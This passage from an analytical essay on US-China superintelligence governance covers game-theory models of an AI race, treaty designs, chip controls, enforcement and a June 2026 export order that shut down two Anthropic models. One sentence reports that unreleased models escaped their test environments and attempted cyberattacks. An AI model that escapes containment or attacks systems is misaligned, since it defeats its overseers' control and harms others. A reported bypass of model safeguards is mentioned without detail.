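| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| United States accelerates | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

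Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although they would get 6 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to be careful is worth little.

If both governments fear the technology more, and *c* is 4, the payoffs change:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
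| United States accelerates | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

A country that accelerates against a careful rival now gets 4.4 instead of 6, so neither country has a reason to break a mutual promise. But a race is stable too, because a country that slows down alone drops from 2 to −0.4. The first game becomes the second when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2.4 in this example.

Fear of the technology therefore makes agreement possible, but each government still has to believe that the other will keep to it. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also careful is above 2.4 ÷ *c*. This threshold falls as both sides' fear of AI grows, from 60 per cent when *c* is 4 to 24 per cent when *c* is 10. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough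 that the other is constrained too.

The RAND model compares careful with hasty development, while *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models a halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as winning would be good, building alone is worse than a mutual pause once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). For someone who thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad, that threshold is 10 per cent, and at 99 times as bad it is 1 per cent.

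The post is right that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the harm from losing does affect how confident a government must be that its rival will pause. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a government should pause when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 per cent sure.

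The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic, arguing that states will race even at a high risk of extinction because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize. This reasoning is sound for a government that expects its rival to race, since slowing down alone would give up the prize without removing the danger. It fails if the rival would also stop, because the danger would then come from the government's own project.

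In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. The two tables suggest that this holds only if both governments fear the technology enough and each has good evidence about the other. In the companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) address the need for evidence, arguing that developers can work under constraints that others can verify and audit.

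Repeated dealings help rivals cooperate in many games because each can punish the other later, but this may not hold for AI. Abraham and colleagues assume that the game ends once one country has AGI, leaving no later round in which to retaliate. They find cooperation easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful. The United States and China end up sabotaging each other in Root's basic game, and repetition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the risk of a catastrophe for both countries.

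### Whether the leader will give up its lead

These simple games treat the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one of them be ahead, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe while pausing carries none. They find four possible situations, which call for different things from a treaty:

| Situation | When it arises | What a treaty could add |
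|---|---|---|
| Both pause | Both think catastrophe far worse than defeat | Little, since each would stop anyway |
| Both would pause together | Each fears that the other will exploit its restraint | Evidence that the other has stopped |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard fears catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake | Rewards or penalties for the laggard |
| Both race | Fear of defeat outweighs fear of catastrophe | Little, until one of those fears changes |

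Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the paper's assumption that a pause is perfectly safe favours a moratorium. However, the paper also reports that states race more readily when they are sure that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress in AI may therefore make states more tempted to race as well as more afraid.

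Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, thinks an AI arms control deal between the United States and China is "exceedingly unlikely" for now. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, he argues that rivals limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal, or when one had concluded that it could not win. The SALT II, START and New START treaties gave Washington and Moscow identical caps. The test bans of 1963 and 1974 came after both had collected plenty of test data.

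McGuire treats the INF Treaty as the exception that supports the second half of the rule. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the Americans led stayed legal. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had decided his country could no longer afford the arms race.

McGuire estimates that American developers lead China by six months to a year, but China still believes it can overtake them. Washington should therefore lengthen its lead until Beijing decides that it cannot catch up and would do better to settle early. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that American policymakers have in mind a lead of up to two years, to be reached partly by closing loopholes in chip export controls.

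China may not respond as the Soviet Union did. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten what they call "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. China's conduct on nuclear weapons supports their view of its motives. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), China is resisting a three-way treaty with the United States and Russia, partly because its arsenal is smaller.

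McGuire's history is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only deals between Washington and Moscow. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up a building programme that could have outbuilt every rival, and Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in battleships. The United States spent less to keep the peace, and Japan avoided a race it would have lost. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, partly because it resented the ratio.

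McGuire's advice also conflicts with the models. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest when two countries are nearly level, while McGuire finds that treaties need parity. Both can be right. During the Cold War neither side expected another thousand missiles to bring victory, so parity was a stalemate that a treaty could formalize. If the next AI training run might be decisive, parity gives both sides a reason to race. A long American lead would make the United States less tempted to race, but it could also frighten China into doing something more drastic.

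A government's willingness to agree therefore depends more on what it fears most than on who is ahead. McGuire says both governments treat the risks of AI as important but secondary to leadership. As long as that is true, the country in the lead has little reason to accept the draft by Scher and colleagues, which openly "cedes the U.S. technological lead". A government that expected superintelligence to escape anyone's control would care less about building it first.

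### Bringing in outsiders

A treaty between the two leading countries would leave others free to continue the work it restricts. According to MIRI's technical governance team, researchers might then move abroad, member states might secretly place work in countries without inspections, and companies that bore the cost of the rules would lobby against them. Members would also have to pay to monitor other countries, which is a heavy burden for a small country that joins early.

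The team's main answer to countries that stay outside the treaty is to deny them chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three American and Korean companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, a country outside the treaty could hardly build modern AI hardware, and the chips it already had would gradually wear out. The plan depends on China joining. Mahmood puts China's production of AI computing power at about 4 per cent of America's, but if China stayed out, it would have strong reasons to produce more and to supply others.

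In return, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved work, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical support and the costs of monitoring. Outsiders would be banned from selling AI services to members. The bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology and has a similar weakness, because inspectors must also monitor the shared computing power. A smaller country would also have to trust the United States and China not to cut off its access during an unrelated dispute.

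### Stopping a violator

If denial and diplomacy fail, Scher and colleagues would start with economic sanctions and let countries escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. The MIRI team describes an escalation from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware and, in extreme cases, destroying it. These measures could apply to any country credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had signed.

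North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The UN Security Council responded to the test with sanctions, which it later made much harsher. The sanctions have impoverished the country without disarming it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that North Korea shows no interest in slowing its work on delivery systems.

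The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice without surrendering what it built as a member. The MIRI draft tries to close this gap. A departing country would have twelve months to help disable its chip clusters, and it would remain subject to force if it then raced to build superintelligence. This would work for a small country that wanted to leave on good terms, but nobody could easily make the United States or China hand over its chips.

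Speed makes the problem worse. North Korea needed nearly four years to get from withdrawal to its first test. A country that kept 100,000 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of top speed could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ ÷ (10⁵ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. Sanctions take months to agree and years to hurt. They can deter a government that is thinking about a breach, but they cannot interrupt a run that has begun.

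Syria's case shows how a powerful ally can shield a violator. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International inspectors later found that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's investigation in 2017, and American strikes in 2017 and 2018 neither removed the government nor established what chemical weapons it still had. In April 2021 the convention's members imposed a minor penalty by suspending Syria's voting rights.

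The threat of force brought Syria into the convention and led to the removal of most of its stockpile, which is more than sanctions achieved in North Korea, but it did not produce lasting compliance. An AI treaty that let the United States and China each block enforcement would face the same obstacle as the Security Council, because either country could protect itself and its partners.

The MIRI team also cites Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged. That example is now less persuasive because, according to Perry World House, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate an end to the programme had not succeeded by November 2026.

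Using force against a nuclear power could start a far larger war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the theory of "mutual assured AI malfunction", proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They predict that, with or without a treaty, great powers will launch cyberattacks on one another's data centres, or even bomb them, to prevent rivals from building superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might launch limited strikes rather than accept permanent subordination.

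Supporters of a treaty can cite this prediction, since agreed inspections are a safer way to stop a rival than missiles. But a clause permitting force would also give a government a legal excuse to attack a competitor. The standard of proof for a strike would have to be far higher than for an inspection, because a government could apologise for an unnecessary visit but hardly for bombing a lawful data centre. In the earlier example of an automatic monitor, about a third of the suspects were innocent even after a second check.

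### The June 2026 order on two models

Treaties also depend on governments enforcing the rules at home. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take a frontier model away from users within hours. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" in the world, including foreigners on its own staff. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

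The order followed a hurried 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Some people suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

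The government cited as its legal basis the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. It is unclear whether the rules cover a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

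The order applied regardless of what a foreign user wanted the models for, so in that respect it was a technology-based control. But it restricted access rather than development, and only for the two models it named, so Anthropic could go on training larger ones. A list of names is unambiguous, and a government can issue one quickly when it learns something alarming. However, it can only name models that already exist, which is too late if the danger lies in creating them.

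Rasser objects that the government had no trusted procedure for testing Amazon's claim and no remedy milder than a licence requirement that shut the models down worldwide, but does not claim that the government's fears were baseless. Rasser proposes a security review agency with its own emergency powers, safeguards against capture by companies, and mutual recognition with allies. The episode also suggests that treaty drafters should expect states to suspect commercial motives behind every emergency measure if a government can restrict one company's product on the basis of a competitor's unpublished evidence.

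### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States has made the most progress with its own companies, but through voluntary commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, commits developers to internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, with monitoring during training as well as after release. The accord sets no ceiling on training and, as Mahmood points out, does not legally compel developers to comply. In early December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would have safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the month.

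Governments disagreed openly at the United Nations a week before the signing. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, describes the meetings. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

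The alarm was partly due to a series of incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace. In the game, such events raise *c* in both China and the United States.

Britain has proposed a more modest agreement, which as announced would not ban any class of AI system. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The government will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

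AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Two months later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government explained how this would work. Like the autonomous weapons talks, the understanding covers the use of AI but not its development.

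China's view of a limit on development is harder to establish. Its most senior intelligence official has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule, Mahmood writes, and Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. These remarks show the fear of the technology that is needed for agreement under the treaty and research-control models, but not that China would accept inspectors or a limit set while it is behind.

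The wider state of arms control is poor. New START has expired without a successor, and the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House nevertheless sees more room for cooperation on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on either alone.

### What a halt would cost

Opponents first object that people would lose benefits. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The warning about China concerns a one-sided halt, and supporters of a treaty mostly agree with it. But innovation would still be lost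 if China stopped too.

Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's AI and that their draft exempts safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. The halt might last for decades, and patients who would have benefited from a more capable general model would go without it. Whether the halt justifies that loss depends almost entirely on how risky one thinks it is to continue AI development. The draft's supporters put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

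Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last longer if the work of making AI safe proved hard. A shorter halt would be less of a burden, and some developers hope that AI systems will soon do much of the research needed to make their successors safe, so that a brief pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may themselves be unsafe to rely on. Under their proposal, governments would lift the restrictions after researchers had built up years of success on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and after protections against misuse were in place.

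Others would rather adapt to AI by strengthening computer networks and public health than stop it. Scher and colleagues support such defences but doubt they can be enough. Some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have capable AI before anyone has repaired the weak points. This argument is strong for biology but weaker for software, where defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first.

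Critics also object that the restrictions would concentrate power in the governments that control the chips and watch the researchers. Supporters answer that an unrestricted race could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence.

A halt gives cheats an advantage, and this is its hardest drawback to reduce. If the honest countries stop, a secret project has less competition and more to gain. Governments could slow cheats down by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing models, and they accept that this gives less warning of a breach. They also concede that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

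Because no government is ready to accept all this at once, Scher and colleagues propose a staged approach. Countries would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then develop verification methods, and only later accept binding limits. Nuclear arms control developed in much the same way. Other supporters of a ban object to the delay. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, and every year of preparation leaves more chips to find and better algorithms in circulation.

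Drafters could reduce that danger by setting a date for each stage and naming events that would start the next one early. Wagman suggests a similar pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Drafters should also choose carefully what governments disclose in the first stage. In earlier models of the race, cited by Roussel and colleagues, rivals who knew too much about each other's progress took greater risks with safety. Governments could therefore begin by exchanging chip inventories and accident reports while keeping their best models' test scores private.
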